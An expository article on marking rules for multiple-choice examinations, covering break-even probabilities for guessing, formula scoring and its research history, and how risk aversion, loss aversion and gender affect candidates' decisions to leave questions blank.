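# Negative marking, formula scoring and certainty-based marking in examinations

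## Marking rules and when it pays to answer

An examination's marking rule sets how many marks a candidate gets for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. Most people meet such rules in multiple-choice tests, where the candidate picks one answer to each question from a short list, often of four or five. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace the format to American schools, citing a Kansas reading test of 1916 and an article on true-false questions from 1920. Teachers liked it because it took less time than essays. It was later adopted by universities and medical licensing bodies, where it is now standard.

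A candidate who knows nothing and marks options at random will still get about a fifth of five-option questions and half of true-false questions right. Number-right scoring gives full credit for these guesses, since a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. Negative marking is any rule that subtracts points for a wrong answer. Kanzow and colleagues found 21 distinct marking rules in 258 sources, and 17 of those rules subtract points for wrong answers. The harshest, from 1923, subtracts three points for a wrong answer to a true-false question.

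Marking rules must also specify how candidates may respond. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study that applies examination rules to language models, separates the response mode (mark one option, leave a blank, strike out wrong options) from the rule that turns responses into points. A penalty for wrong answers gives candidates a choice about whether to answer only if they may leave a question blank or tick "I don't know".

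### The break-even probability

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. Let p be the probability that the candidate's best answer is right. If she answers, she gains 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so on average she earns

p − L(1 − p).

A blank earns 0. Answering is therefore better when p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, or

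p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. A candidate who wants the highest average mark should leave the question blank if their chance of being right is below this value. If their chance equals it, the choice makes no difference.

The table gives the break-even probability for six penalties. It also gives the average gain or loss from answering when the candidate has narrowed the question to two options (p = 1/2) and when she is guessing blindly among four (p = 1/4). Three of the rows use formula scoring, which sets L at 1/(k−1) on a question with k options so that blind guessing gains nothing on average.

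| Penalty L | Break-even probability | Average from a 50–50 answer | Average from a blind guess among four | Where the penalty occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.50 | +0.25 | Number-right scoring |
| 1/4 | 20% | +0.38 | +0.06 | Formula scoring, five options |
| 1/3 | 25% | +0.33 | 0 | Formula scoring, four options |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −0.50 | Formula scoring, true-false |
| 3 | 75% | −1.00 | −2.00 | The 1923 true-false rule |
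| 9 | 90% | −4.00 | −6.50 | Some tests of language models |

An examiner who wants candidates to answer only when they are more than t sure can rearrange the formula to set the penalty, L, at t/(1 − t). *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses this version to score language models told to abstain below a stated probability. The penalty rises steeply near certainty, from L = 9 for a threshold of 90% to L = 99 for one of 99%.

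Some rules give credit for blanks and deduct nothing for errors. These are often equivalent to rules that penalise errors and give nothing for blanks. Adding L, the penalty for an error, to every outcome and dividing by 1 + L makes a right answer worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and a blank L/(1 + L), which is also the break-even probability. So a rule with L = 3 gives a candidate the same incentive to answer as a rule that gives three quarters of a point for a blank and deducts nothing for errors. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, a report for the US Air Force, treat number-right scoring, formula scoring and harsher rules as one family whose members differ only in what a blank is worth. A few rules both gave credit for blanks and penalised errors. One that Kanzow and colleagues date to 1930 gave 0.7 points for a blank on a true-false question and deducted a full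 point for an error. By the same algebra, its break-even probability is 85%.

On a multiple-choice question with k options, the candidate's estimate p of the probability that her favourite option is correct must be at least 1/k, since the probabilities add up to 1. Under number-right scoring the break-even probability is zero, so she should never leave a blank. Under formula scoring it is 1/k, so answering is never worse than leaving a blank, and is better if she favours one option even slightly. Budescu and Bar-Hillel prove this in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) for any candidate who wants to maximise her expected score. Leaving a blank can improve her expected score only when L exceeds 1/(k−1).

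Questions that require a written answer have no such floor. Massengill and Shuford point out that candidates can still guess on them, since a candidate who thinks of one possible answer faces a choice between "this is right" and "something else is". The same break-even rule applies, but p can be close to zero, so even a small penalty makes a wild guess worse than leaving the question blank.

All this assumes that the candidate can judge p accurately. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated candidate who feels 80% sure of each of a set of answers gets 80% of them right. If she feels 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time, she will still answer when L = 3, because 80% is above the break-even 75%, and she will lose 0.6 points per question on average. Underconfidence also loses marks. A candidate with a 60% chance of being right who believes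 it to be 40% will leave the question blank when L = 1, and forgo an average of 0.2 points each time. Frary's 1988 teaching text, *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, adds the case of misinformation, in which a candidate who firmly believes something false does better if timidity keeps her from answering.

### One candidate, 100 questions

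A candidate faces 100 questions with four options each. She knows 60 of the answers. On another 20 she has partial knowledge, which here means she can rule out two options but has no idea which of the other two is right. On the last 20 she knows nothing. If she answers everything, she can expect 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

Her average mark then depends on the penalty and on how much she chooses to answer:

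| Penalty L | Answers everything | Leaves the 20 unknown questions blank | Leaves the 20 narrowed questions blank as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

With L = 1/3, the 20 unknown questions are worth nothing on average whether she guesses or leaves them blank, as the rule intends. On the 20 narrowed questions she can expect 10 right and 10 wrong, for a gain of 10 − 10/3, or 6.7 marks. If the word "penalty" frightens her into leaving them blank, she loses that expected gain. Answering them carries little risk, because she would end up below 60 only if she got fewer than five of the 20 right, which at even odds happens about six times in a thousand.

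At L = 1, on average, answering the narrowed questions gains her nothing and answering the unknown ones loses her 10 marks. At L = 3, she can expect to lose 20 marks on the narrowed questions and 40 on the unknown ones. If she answers everything, these losses cancel the 60 marks from the answers she knows, and her expected total is zero.

A high penalty also hides partial knowledge from the examiner. Suppose a second candidate knows the same 60 answers but is wholly ignorant about the other 40. If both candidates try to maximise their marks, the first averages 75 and the second 70 under number-right scoring, compared with 66.7 and 60 when L = 1/3. When L = 3, both leave 40 blanks and score 60, because the penalty is too high for the first candidate to gain by using partial knowledge.

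When L = 1/3, blind guessing on the 20 unknown questions doesn't change the expected mark, but it makes the actual mark vary with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The calculation so far is based on every mark being worth the same to the candidate, which is often false when there is a pass mark. Someone who expects 60 and needs 70 has little to lose by guessing. Frary's self-test gives "guess at every opportunity" as the correct advice for a candidate who needs a score well above her ability.

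### What an examiner may want from a rule

A penalty for wrong answers has almost no effect if every candidate answers every question. A candidate who gets R of the N questions right and loses L marks for each wrong answer scores R − L(N − R), which equals (1 + L)R − LN. This score rises linearly with R, so the candidates finish in the same order whatever the value of L.

Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated examinations with five-option questions and penalties of 0, 1/4 and 1 mark for a wrong answer. They set each pass mark at the expected score of a candidate who knows half the answers and guesses the rest, which gave pass marks of 60%, 50% and 20% respectively. The same candidates passed under all three rules. Had the pass mark stayed at 60%, candidates would have needed to know 50%, 60% and 75% of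 the answers respectively, so larger penalties would have made the examination stricter but no more accurate. The simulation assumes that everybody answers every question and nobody has partial knowledge, so it cannot show how a penalty affects behaviour. But it does show that, if the pass mark is adjusted for the penalty, the penalty can improve the measurement only by changing how candidates behave.

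An accurate test is both reliable and valid. Reliability is how consistently a test would rank the same candidates if they sat it again with different questions. Blind guessing lowers reliability because some of the differences between candidates' scores are then due to luck, so a penalty that persuades candidates to leave a question blank rather than guess blindly should raise it. Validity is how far a score reflects the knowledge it is meant to measure. A penalty can lower validity, because whether a candidate leaves a blank depends on her willingness to take risks as well as on what she knows. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (2017), give this effect of risk-taking as one reason for number-right scoring, along with its simplicity and the credit it gives for partial knowledge.

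A penalty for wrong answers can reduce the effect of luck on marks but make them depend more on candidates' willingness to take risks. Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, had 337 trainee radiologists in the Netherlands sit one half of a true-false test with a penalty of 1 and a "don't know" option, and the other half under number-right scoring. Reliability averaged 0.74 with the penalty and 0.62 without it (1 would be perfect). But use of "don't know" explained a further 8% of the variation in the penalised marks after allowing for knowledge, gender and length of training, which the researchers attributed to differences in willingness to take risks.

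A fair rule would give the same mark to two candidates who know the same amount, but neither number-right scoring nor negative marking guarantees this. Under number-right scoring the luckier guesser scores higher, and under negative marking the bolder candidate may. The second problem is arguably worse, because luck tends to even out over a long test or a series of tests, while a timid candidate is likely to be timid every time.

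Some examiners think part of a test's purpose is to get candidates to admit what they do not know, and medical faculties have an obvious reason to think so. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study at a Portuguese medical school, lists this as the second purpose of formula scoring, after removing random noise. It notes that students answer nearly every question under number-right scoring, so they get no practice at admitting ignorance. For examiners who take this view, it is not a flaw that a mark depends partly on a student's judgement of her own knowledge, as Ravesloot and colleagues concede about their own result. But a blank is poor evidence of good judgement, since the student may have correctly recognised a gap in her knowledge or may only have been nervous.

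van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, draw the practical conclusion from the records of 5,914 Dutch medical students. If the aim is to follow the growth of knowledge, they suggest, dropping the penalty may give more valid scores. If the aim includes teaching students to monitor themselves, they see a case for keeping it, or for certainty-based marking, in which candidates state how sure they are of each answer and greater certainty earns more if right and costs more if wrong.

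Penalties might still improve study habits, because a student who expects to lose marks for errors has a reason to find out beforehand what she knows. The evidence for this is thin. Van Wijk and colleagues cite earlier work in which students generally found certainty-based marking helpful for focusing their learning, but those are students' opinions, and separate evidence would be needed to show a change in how they study.

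Kanzow and colleagues firmly favour number-right scoring. They argue that it is easy to calculate and explain, and that courts in some countries, including Germany, may not accept rules that subtract marks. They also think it unreasonable to discourage candidates from answering, but their calculations cannot settle this last point because they assume that every candidate answers every question.

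## Formula scoring: how the correction for guessing works and whether it improves measurement

Formula scoring is nearly as old as the multiple-choice test. Andrà and Magnano (2011), in *Multiple-choice math tests*, trace the debate over it to the American psychologists Louis Thurstone (1919) and Karl Holzinger (1924). Kanzow and colleagues credit William McCall with the true-false version, right answers minus wrong answers, in 1920, and Holzinger with the general formula for any number of options. Formula scoring was introduced because, as Frary recounts, multiple-choice scores ran higher than scores on comparable tests with written answers, and many teachers regarded marks gained by guessing as ill gotten. It was usually called the "correction for guessing", a name Frary considers badly misleading because the corrected score is not what the candidate would have earned without guessing.

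### Estimating how many answers a candidate knew

An examiner can count the right answers, R, and the wrong ones, W, but would like to know how many answers the candidate actually knew. Suppose that on each question with k options the candidate either knows the answer and marks it, or knows nothing and then leaves a blank or picks at random. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess. Blind guesses fail k − 1 times for every time they succeed, so W failures suggest about W/(k − 1) lucky successes hidden among the right answers. Subtracting them gives an estimate of the answers known:

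S = R − W/(k − 1).

In Frary's example, a candidate takes a test of 50 five-option questions, gets 25 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. The 12 wrong answers suggest three lucky guesses, so S = 25 − 3 = 22.

If candidates really do either know the answer or guess, their expected score under the formula doesn't depend on the number of options. A candidate who knows half the answers averages 50% on both true-false and five-option questions. Kanzow and colleagues compared the formula with 20 other rules and found this property in none of them. Across all 21 rules, the same candidate's expected score on a five-option test ranges from −60% to 92%.

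The estimate is right on average, but luck still moves individual scores. The number of lucky guesses follows a binomial distribution, as *Effect of Chance Success Due To Guessing on Error of Measurement* explains. If Frary's candidate knew 22 answers and guessed at 15, she could expect 3 lucky guesses, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. With five lucky guesses her corrected score would be 24.5, and with only one it would be 19.5. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, notes that on true-false tests zero is the most likely corrected score for someone who guesses throughout, but that most such people will score something else. On 100 questions, only about 8% would score exactly zero.

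### Where the know-or-guess assumption fails

Most candidates know something about the questions they cannot answer. Frary considers one who can rule out a single option on each of 15 four-option questions and picks at random among the other three. She can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, which gives 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points, although she knew none of the answers. In general, a candidate who rules out j wrong options and guesses among the rest gains, on average,

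j/((k − j)(k − 1))

points per question.

| Options per question | None ruled out | One ruled out | Two ruled out | Three ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +0.25 | +1.00 | – |
| 4 | 0 | +0.11 | +0.33 | +1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.17 | +0.38 |

S therefore overstates how many answers a person with partial knowledge knows. An examiner who wants to reward partial knowledge may not mind, but this is one reason a formula score can't substitute for the score on a written-answer version of the same test. Another reason, given by Frary, is that people recognise answers they could not have produced.

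Misinformation makes S too low. A candidate who knows 30 answers and is confidently wrong about 6 four-option questions gets a formula score of 28, because the formula deducts two marks for lucky guesses she never made. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) analysed six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice questions and proved that misinformation always produces a lower expected score than complete ignorance. Slips also lower the score. As Kanzow and colleagues point out, a candidate who knows the answer but marks the wrong box receives the same penalty as one who guessed wrong.

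Badly written options change the odds of guessing correctly. To train teachers, Frary wrote a demonstration test in which every question has at least one absurd option, such as Cape Town for the capital of Burkina Faso. Anyone who spots the absurdity is choosing among three options, where a penalty of 1/2 would cancel the expected gain from guessing. The actual penalty is 1/3, so even a candidate who knows nothing else gains by guessing.

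Options written to catch common mistakes can lower a weak student's chance of success below that of random guessing. A weak mathematics student may make a common error, find the result among the options and mark it with confidence. Andrà and Magnano looked for signs of blind guessing in tests for new students at the University of Turin. The tests had four options per question and no penalty for wrong answers. They fitted statistical models in which the weakest students' chance of success could fall towards zero, and compared them with a model that held it at 25% or above. The model with the 25% minimum should fit better if students who don't know the answer guess at random.

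The 25% floor raised the estimated reliability only for some subjects. For 150 questions on Italian vocabulary and grammar, reliability rose from 0.957 to 0.979. For 86 mathematics questions given to 500 students in 2004, it fell from 0.954 to 0.944, and for a second mathematics pool given to 409 students in 2005, it fell from 0.930 to 0.915. Blind guessing may therefore be more common when questions ask for recall than when they ask for calculation. The evidence is indirect, though. Andrà and Magnano had no proper significance test for the difference between the models, and students had little reason to guess because those who failed were only advised to attend extra tutorials.

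Guessers may also favour certain answers. One of the 21 rules, which Kanzow and colleagues trace to Cronbach in 1942, deducts 62/38 of a point for marking a true statement false but only 38/62 for marking a false statement true. With these penalties, a guesser who marks "true" 62% of the time scores zero on average. Kanzow and colleagues reject the rule because examiners usually care equally about both kinds of statement.

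### Which guesses the penalty discourages

Under formula scoring, the break-even probability of a correct answer on a question with k options is 1/k, so a candidate who can correctly rule out even one option should answer. On a five-option question, she then has at least a 25% chance of being right, which is above the break-even probability of 20%.

For years, according to Frary, examiners commonly told candidates not to guess if unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected that candidates who ignored this advice would probably outscore equally able candidates who followed it. He suggested telling candidates to answer whenever they could eliminate an option or even had a hunch, and to leave a question blank only if their answer would be a wild guess. By 1988 almost all formula-scored tests carried instructions of this kind.

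Andrà and Magnano describe Italian examiners who still held the older view and used the formula in competitive admissions because they thought guessing gave an unfair advantage over "honest" candidates. The penalty can increase that advantage, since honest candidates miss marks that shrewd guessers gain. Examiners could train everyone to guess when they can rule out an option, but that would teach the habit the examiners had hoped to suppress, which is weighing up the options instead of solving the problem.

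### Lord's case for the formula

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), tried to justify the formula with a weaker assumption than know-or-guess, which he called "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (1974; journal version 1975). He assumed that if the same candidate took a test under formula-scoring instructions and under number-right instructions, the two answer sheets would be identical except that random guesses would fill any blanks left under formula scoring. The candidate may be certain, half sure or mistaken about the questions she answers, as long as the ones she leaves blank are those on which she could do no better than guess blindly.

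If that is true, formula scoring has less random error. Suppose the candidate leaves M questions blank and has a formula score of S. Under number-right instructions she fills the M blanks at random and gets X of them right. Applying the formula to the completed sheet gives

S + (kX − M)/(k − 1).

On average X equals M/k, so the second term averages zero. Its variance is M/(k − 1). The completed sheet therefore yields the original score plus noise. Because the completed sheet has no blanks, its formula score contains the same information as its number-right score. With five options per question, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2 points for 20 blanks and 4.5 points for 80. A 1988 dissertation, *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, states that the formula score is therefore more reliable whenever there are any omissions, provided that candidates omit only the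 questions on which they would guess at random. The benefit is greatest for candidates who leave many blanks. Lord (1974), in *Relative Efficiency of Number-Right and Formula Scores*, derived a way to estimate the relative precision of the two scores at each level of ability.

Andrà and Magnano object that formula scoring is pointless if Lord's assumption holds. They show that a candidate's expected formula score is then a rescaled version of her expected number-right score. Their calculation is correct, but it does not address Lord's argument, which was about how far actual scores differ from expected ones.

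A more serious problem is the candidate who leaves questions blank when she could have done better than chance. If she would have got a fraction 1/k + d of her M blanks right, she loses M × d × k/(k − 1) points on average by not answering them. With 20 blanks and five options, a success rate of 29% instead of 20% makes this loss about 2.2 points, which equals the standard deviation of the luck removed by leaving them blank. With 80 blanks, a success rate of 24.5% is enough for the two to be equal, because the loss grows in proportion to the number of blanks and the standard deviation only with its square root. Lord's case therefore depends on how well candidates recognise when they would be guessing blindly.

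### Would the omitted answers have been blind guesses?

The most direct test is to ask candidates to answer the questions they omitted. Frary's bibliography describes two such studies from 1977. Cross and Frary had one group answer the questions they had omitted under formula scoring, and found that they did better than chance. The gains were related to personality, a first sign of the differences in willingness to guess that later research studied. Rowley and Traub found that candidates could beat chance even on questions they believed they knew nothing about.

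William Angoff and William Schrader, also at ETS, instead compared equivalent groups given different instructions. If people omit only questions on which they would guess blindly, a group told to answer everything should have the same average formula score as a group told about the penalty, because the gains and losses from the extra guesses cancel out. If people also omit questions they partly know, the first group should score higher. Angoff and Schrader (1981), in *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores*, tested this on two forms of the verbal section of the SAT, the American college admission test, on a College Board chemistry test, and on parts of the GMAT, the business school admission test. Formula scores were directly comparable under the two sets of instructions. In their later journal article, *A Study of Hypothesis Basic to the Use of Rights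 and Formula Scores* (1984), they concluded that there was no reason to expect people to do better than chance on the questions they had left blank.

Albanese reanalysed Angoff and Schrader's data in 1986 and estimated that success on the omitted questions was above chance in one of the study's two phases. He also questioned the use of volunteers and suggested that the two sets of instructions might have contaminated each other. Angoff and Schrader stood by their conclusion in *A Rejoinder to Albanese, 'The Correction for Guessing'*, replying that excluding volunteers would rule out nearly all experiments and that Albanese's index of success gave uninterpretable results in small samples. Guo (2016), in *Predicting Rights-Only Score Distributions from Data Collected Under Formula Score Instructions*, used a statistical model to estimate how test-takers would have done on the questions they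 omitted, and put the success rate close to chance or slightly above it.

These findings conflict less than they appear to in the exchange. Suppose one candidate in ten leaves 20 five-option questions blank and would have got 30% of them right. Each of these candidates loses 2.5 points on average, while the average for the whole group falls by only 0.25. Angoff and Schrader wanted to know whether a change of instructions would disturb the meaning of the score scale. A group average is the right measure for that purpose, but it can hide losses for individuals. Rowley and Traub argued that even if only a few candidates misjudge what they know, the test puts them at an unfair disadvantage and their scores partly measure something other than knowledge. Lord's assumption therefore seems roughly right for large groups, although it is wrong for some of their members.

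Switching to number-right scoring doesn't entirely remove the problem, because some candidates leave blanks even when wrong answers carry no penalty. Andrà and Magnano cite an ETS study of the GRE, an American graduate admission test, in 1984, shortly after the test adopted number-right scoring. Only 44% of candidates answered every question, and 5%, about 3,000 people, left at least 20 blank. Guessing at random on 20 five-option questions would gain a candidate four marks on average.

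### When the two scores give the same ranking

If every candidate answers every question and all the questions have the same number of options, formula scoring ranks candidates exactly as number-right scoring does. This is true of any fixed penalty, because the score then rises in a straight line with the number of right answers. Language models seem to come close to this case. In *Check The Scoreboard*, 31 models' formula-scoring rankings correlated highly with their number-right rankings.

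Even when candidates answer every question, formula scores and number-right scores can rank them differently if the questions have different numbers of options. Frary explains that computers made it easy to score such tests by giving each question its own penalty. Two candidates might answer every question on a test with 10 true-false questions and 10 five-option questions. The first gets all the true-false questions and 5 of the others right, so she has 15 right answers and a formula score of 10 + 5 − 5/4 = 13.75. The second gets 6 true-false questions and all 10 of the others right. He has 16 right answers but a formula score of only 6 − 4 + 10 = 12, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 mark on a true-false question and 1/4 mark on a five-option question.

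### Reliability and validity

Research on whether the formula improves real tests has been inconclusive from early on. Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, reviewed the literature for ETS and could draw no broad conclusion from the experiments, including on how guessing instructions affect validity. Freeman thought that the best correction for a particular test would require separate statistical weights for right answers, wrong answers and sometimes blanks, and that finding these weights might take too much work to be practical.

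Formula scoring is expected to improve validity only slightly, so the effect is easy to miss in a study. In *Formula Scoring and Validity*, Lord (1962) calculated for a restricted case how much validity a test would lose if examiners stopped using the formula. The loss was generally small when expressed as a correlation, but not necessarily small when expressed as the number of questions examiners could remove for the same drop in validity.

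A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a test scored with the formula has a reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.500 with later grades, a common measure of validity. If dropping the formula lowers the reliability to 0.89, standard test theory predicts that the correlation will fall to about 0.497, a difference that few studies could detect. But removing about 10% of the questions, or 18 minutes of testing in a three-hour examination, would have the same effect.

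Lord (1964), in *The Effect of Random Guessing on Test Validity*, then estimated empirically how much validity tests would have lost if candidates had been forced to answer at random the questions they preferred to omit. These estimates would overstate the loss if candidates who were made to answer could use partial knowledge.

Later studies did not settle the matter. According to Frary's summary, a 1973 review by Diamond and Evans reported seemingly contradictory results and weaknesses in the methods. *Random Guessing, Correction for Guessing, and Reliability of Multiple-Choice Test Scores* (1977) discusses why reliability frequently fell when examiners gave correction-for-guessing instructions, the opposite of what Lord's assumption predicts. In 1982, Frary simulated six ways of answering and scoring moderately difficult tests with ample time, and found no discernible advantage for formula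 scoring in reliability or validity.

Andrà and Magnano list further studies on both sides, including one from 1973 that found higher internal consistency (a form of reliability based on how well results on a test's questions agree) and one from 1970 that found no significant gain. Judging by their titles, these studies tested more elaborate ways of crediting partial knowledge, so they provide little evidence about the plain formula. The same is true of two 1975 studies by Kansup and Hakstian. The methods they tested required special training and considerably more time, and showed no significant advantage over number-right scoring once the comparison allowed for the extra time.

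Plain formula scoring can also slow candidates down. Frary notes that some agonise over whether they know enough to answer, and that those who run out of time lose marks on questions they never reached. In the example above, if deliberation slowed candidates by just over a tenth, an examiner could get the same reliability by dropping the penalty and using the time saved for more questions.

In the simulation by Pink and colleagues, the choice of penalty made no difference, but adding questions made pass-fail decisions more accurate. With candidates' knowledge spread evenly from nothing to everything, a test of 24 five-option questions put 90% of them on the correct side of the pass mark, and reaching 95% took 94 questions. With candidates concentrated around the pass mark, 90% accuracy took 71 questions, and 300 questions barely reached 95%.

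Someone who is timid about guessing on the odd-numbered questions will probably be timid on the even-numbered ones too, so differences in timidity can make scores more reliable without making them better measures of knowledge. A rise in reliability therefore supports the formula only if validity does not fall.

The review by Kanzow and colleagues does not resolve these conflicts, because it collected scoring rules and calculated their expected results but did not pool measurements of reliability or validity. It does show that researchers have used "formula scoring" inconsistently, both for penalty rules in general and for at least three specific rules, one of which gives 1/k of a point for a blank and deducts nothing for errors. That rule is mathematically equivalent to the usual formula, but candidates may respond differently to a reward for a blank than to a penalty for an error, so studies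 of "formula scoring" may not all have tested equivalent rules in practice.

Frary concluded in 1988 that the benefits and harms of formula scoring had generally proved minimal, and he offered two possible explanations. Few candidates may be totally ignorant about many questions, which would leave little blind guessing to prevent, or candidates may ignore the advice against it. In either case, they would give much the same answers with or without the penalty.

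He therefore recommended formula scoring only where blind guessing would otherwise be widespread. One case is a speed test, in which candidates run out of time and, with no penalty, would be foolish not to fill in the remaining answers at random. Another is a very difficult test with a low pass mark, such as some used for admission or employment. He preferred number-right scoring for classroom tests and most professional licensing examinations, since well-taught candidates should rarely be totally ignorant. Even in the first two cases, he wanted examiners to check that the formula meaningfully improved reliability and validity, and to find out how many candidates it harmed by leading them to omit questions they should have answered.

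## Risk aversion, gender and the decision to leave a question blank

Two candidates who know the same amount can get different marks under a penalty because one of them leaves more blanks. In the earlier example of 100 questions with L = 1/3, a candidate lost 6.7 marks on average by leaving blank the 20 questions she had narrowed to two options. Researchers have mainly considered three explanations for giving up marks like this: she dislikes risk, she minds losing a mark more than she enjoys gaining one, or she underrates her chance of being right. These explanations predict different patterns of blanks and call for different remedies.

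### How caution raises the break-even probability

A risk-averse candidate will accept a lower average mark for a more certain one. Suppose she would be equally happy with 4 marks for certain or a 50–50 chance of 10 marks or nothing. In a standard (exponential) model of risk aversion, her break-even probability when L = 1/3 rises only from 25% to 26%, because a single question adds so little uncertainty to her total. She would leave a question blank with a 50% chance of answering correctly only if she were so cautious that she preferred 0.4 of a mark for certain to a 50–50 chance of 10 marks or nothing. Risk aversion about the total mark should therefore produce blanks mainly where the candidate is guessing almost blindly, and those blanks barely lower her average mark. The exception is a candidate who thinks she is just above a pass mark and so has good reason to avoid risk.

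Loss aversion can do much more damage. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and losses weigh more heavily. If a candidate judges each question separately and a lost mark weighs λ times as much as a gained one, she will answer only when

p > λL/(1 + λL).

| Penalty L | Break-even, λ = 1 | Break-even, λ = 2 | Break-even, λ = 3 |
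|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | 33% | 43% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 75% |

With four options, L = 1/3 and λ = 2, she answers if she has ruled out two options but leaves the question blank if she has ruled out only one, which means giving up 0.11 marks on average. If λ is above 3, she also leaves the question blank when she has ruled out two, giving up an average of 0.33 marks each time. This effect doesn't shrink as the examination gets longer, because she weighs each question separately.

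Underconfidence alone can explain blanks under a harsher penalty but not under formula scoring, because Budescu and Bar-Hillel's proof that a blank never beats an answer under formula scoring applies to the candidate's own estimate of her chances. It does, however, increase the marks candidates lose through other kinds of caution. A candidate with λ = 2 and a true 50% chance of being right will answer if she judges her chances correctly, but will leave a blank if she thinks they are only 35%. Such blanks are probably most common in subjects where a candidate underrates herself, and rewording the penalty should do little to reduce them.

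Karle, Engelmann and Peitz (2020), in *Student Performance and Loss Aversion*, matched students' results in a multiple-choice examination with the choices they had made between lotteries in a classroom experiment three months earlier. The more loss-averse students left more questions blank and scored worse. Risk aversion, measured in the same experiment, did not explain the blanks, which fits the calculation above.

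### Describing the same marks as gains or losses

If loss aversion causes blanks, the wording of the rule should matter even when the marks are the same. An examiner can tell candidates that they start with full marks, lose 1 for each blank and lose 1 + L for each error. Blanks and errors then both count as losses, so λ cancels and the break-even probability returns to L/(1 + L). Prospect theory also holds that people take more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains, which should reduce blanks further.

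Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Flascher (2002), in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, asked people how certain they would need to be before answering a question in a hypothetical test. People were more willing to guess when they expected a low grade, or when the wording of the rule made them see themselves as facing losses. But most early experiments of this kind compared rules that did not award quite equivalent marks, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the wording.

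Penalising errors and giving credit for blanks can create the same incentives, but they produce different scores. Consider a candidate with 60 right answers, 20 wrong and 20 blank on four-option questions. She scores 53.3 if each error loses 1/3 of a mark, and 65 if each blank earns 1/4 of a mark and errors lose nothing. The examiner must therefore move the grade boundaries to keep the grades the same. Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2005), in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, show that the two rules give the same incentives only to candidates who are indifferent to risk, but that examiners can adjust them to be equivalent for risk-averse candidates too. In their field experiment with real examinations, students' behaviour differed between the rules as risk aversion would predict.

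A cleaner test took place at the University of the Balearic Islands in 2018–19. In 14 sittings of business examinations, each worth between 20% and 33% of the course grade, about half of the 537 students read the usual instructions. On a typical paper, these were 5 points for a right answer, nothing for a blank and −1.25 for an error. The other students read that they would start with 100 points and lose 5 for each blank and 6.25 for each error. Any set of answers earned the same score under both descriptions. Students who read the second description left about 11% of questions blank, compared with 13.5% for the others, a relative fall of 18%.

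However, their scores did not rise. On questions that almost everyone answered under either description, the students who had read about losses got fewer right. The unfamiliar instructions may have made them anxious or distracted them, but the experiment could not show whether they did. Examiners who reworded the rule to reduce omissions would have gained little.

Two other field experiments presented the penalty for wrong answers as credit for blanks and found no overall change in how many questions were left blank. Loss aversion alone should lead to fewer blanks, because a wrong answer no longer loses marks. But the credit also makes a blank a small, certain gain, which appeals to cautious people, and the two effects may cancel out.

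The evidence is also mixed on whether risk aversion or loss aversion is responsible. In a follow-up survey of 166 of the Balearic students, the reworded rule had more effect on the more risk-averse, while loss aversion made no clear difference. This is close to the opposite of what Karle and colleagues found. The survey was small and voluntary, and lottery questions may not separate the two attitudes well. The experiments do establish that some students respond to how a marking rule is described as well as to its arithmetic.

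### Gender and blanks

Most of the research on willingness to guess compares men with women. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) had 406 people in the Boston area answer practice questions from an American history examination in a laboratory, some with a penalty for errors and some without. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one, although Baldiga found no difference between the sexes in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Emphasising that the task was an evaluation did not change the gap.

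In the laboratory, Baldiga could rule out ignorance as the cause by measuring what participants knew separately from whether they chose to answer. Field studies usually cannot do this, but they have many more candidates and real consequences. *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2021) used about 10,000 mathematics tests in which a blank earned nothing on half the questions and one point on the other half. Errors never lost marks. An early version of the study reported that girls and women left more questions blank, by 0.17 standard deviations where a blank earned nothing and by another 0.14 where it earned a point. Iriberri and Rey-Biel considered risk aversion the main factor, but it can't account for the first gap, because answering those questions carried no risk.

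The pattern also varies by subject. Saygin and Atwater (2021), in *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, analysed records from Turkey's university admission test, whose candidates choose different academic tracks. Women in the quantitative track skipped significantly more questions than men, but the other tracks showed no significant difference. Within the quantitative track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, and it reversed in literature. A general dislike of risk should apply in every subject, so self-assessment seems a better explanation for this part of the pattern, and Saygin and Atwater found that it played some role. The International Economic Association's *Gender and task rewards in exams* similarly reports that women's blanks were concentrated in physics and mathematics.

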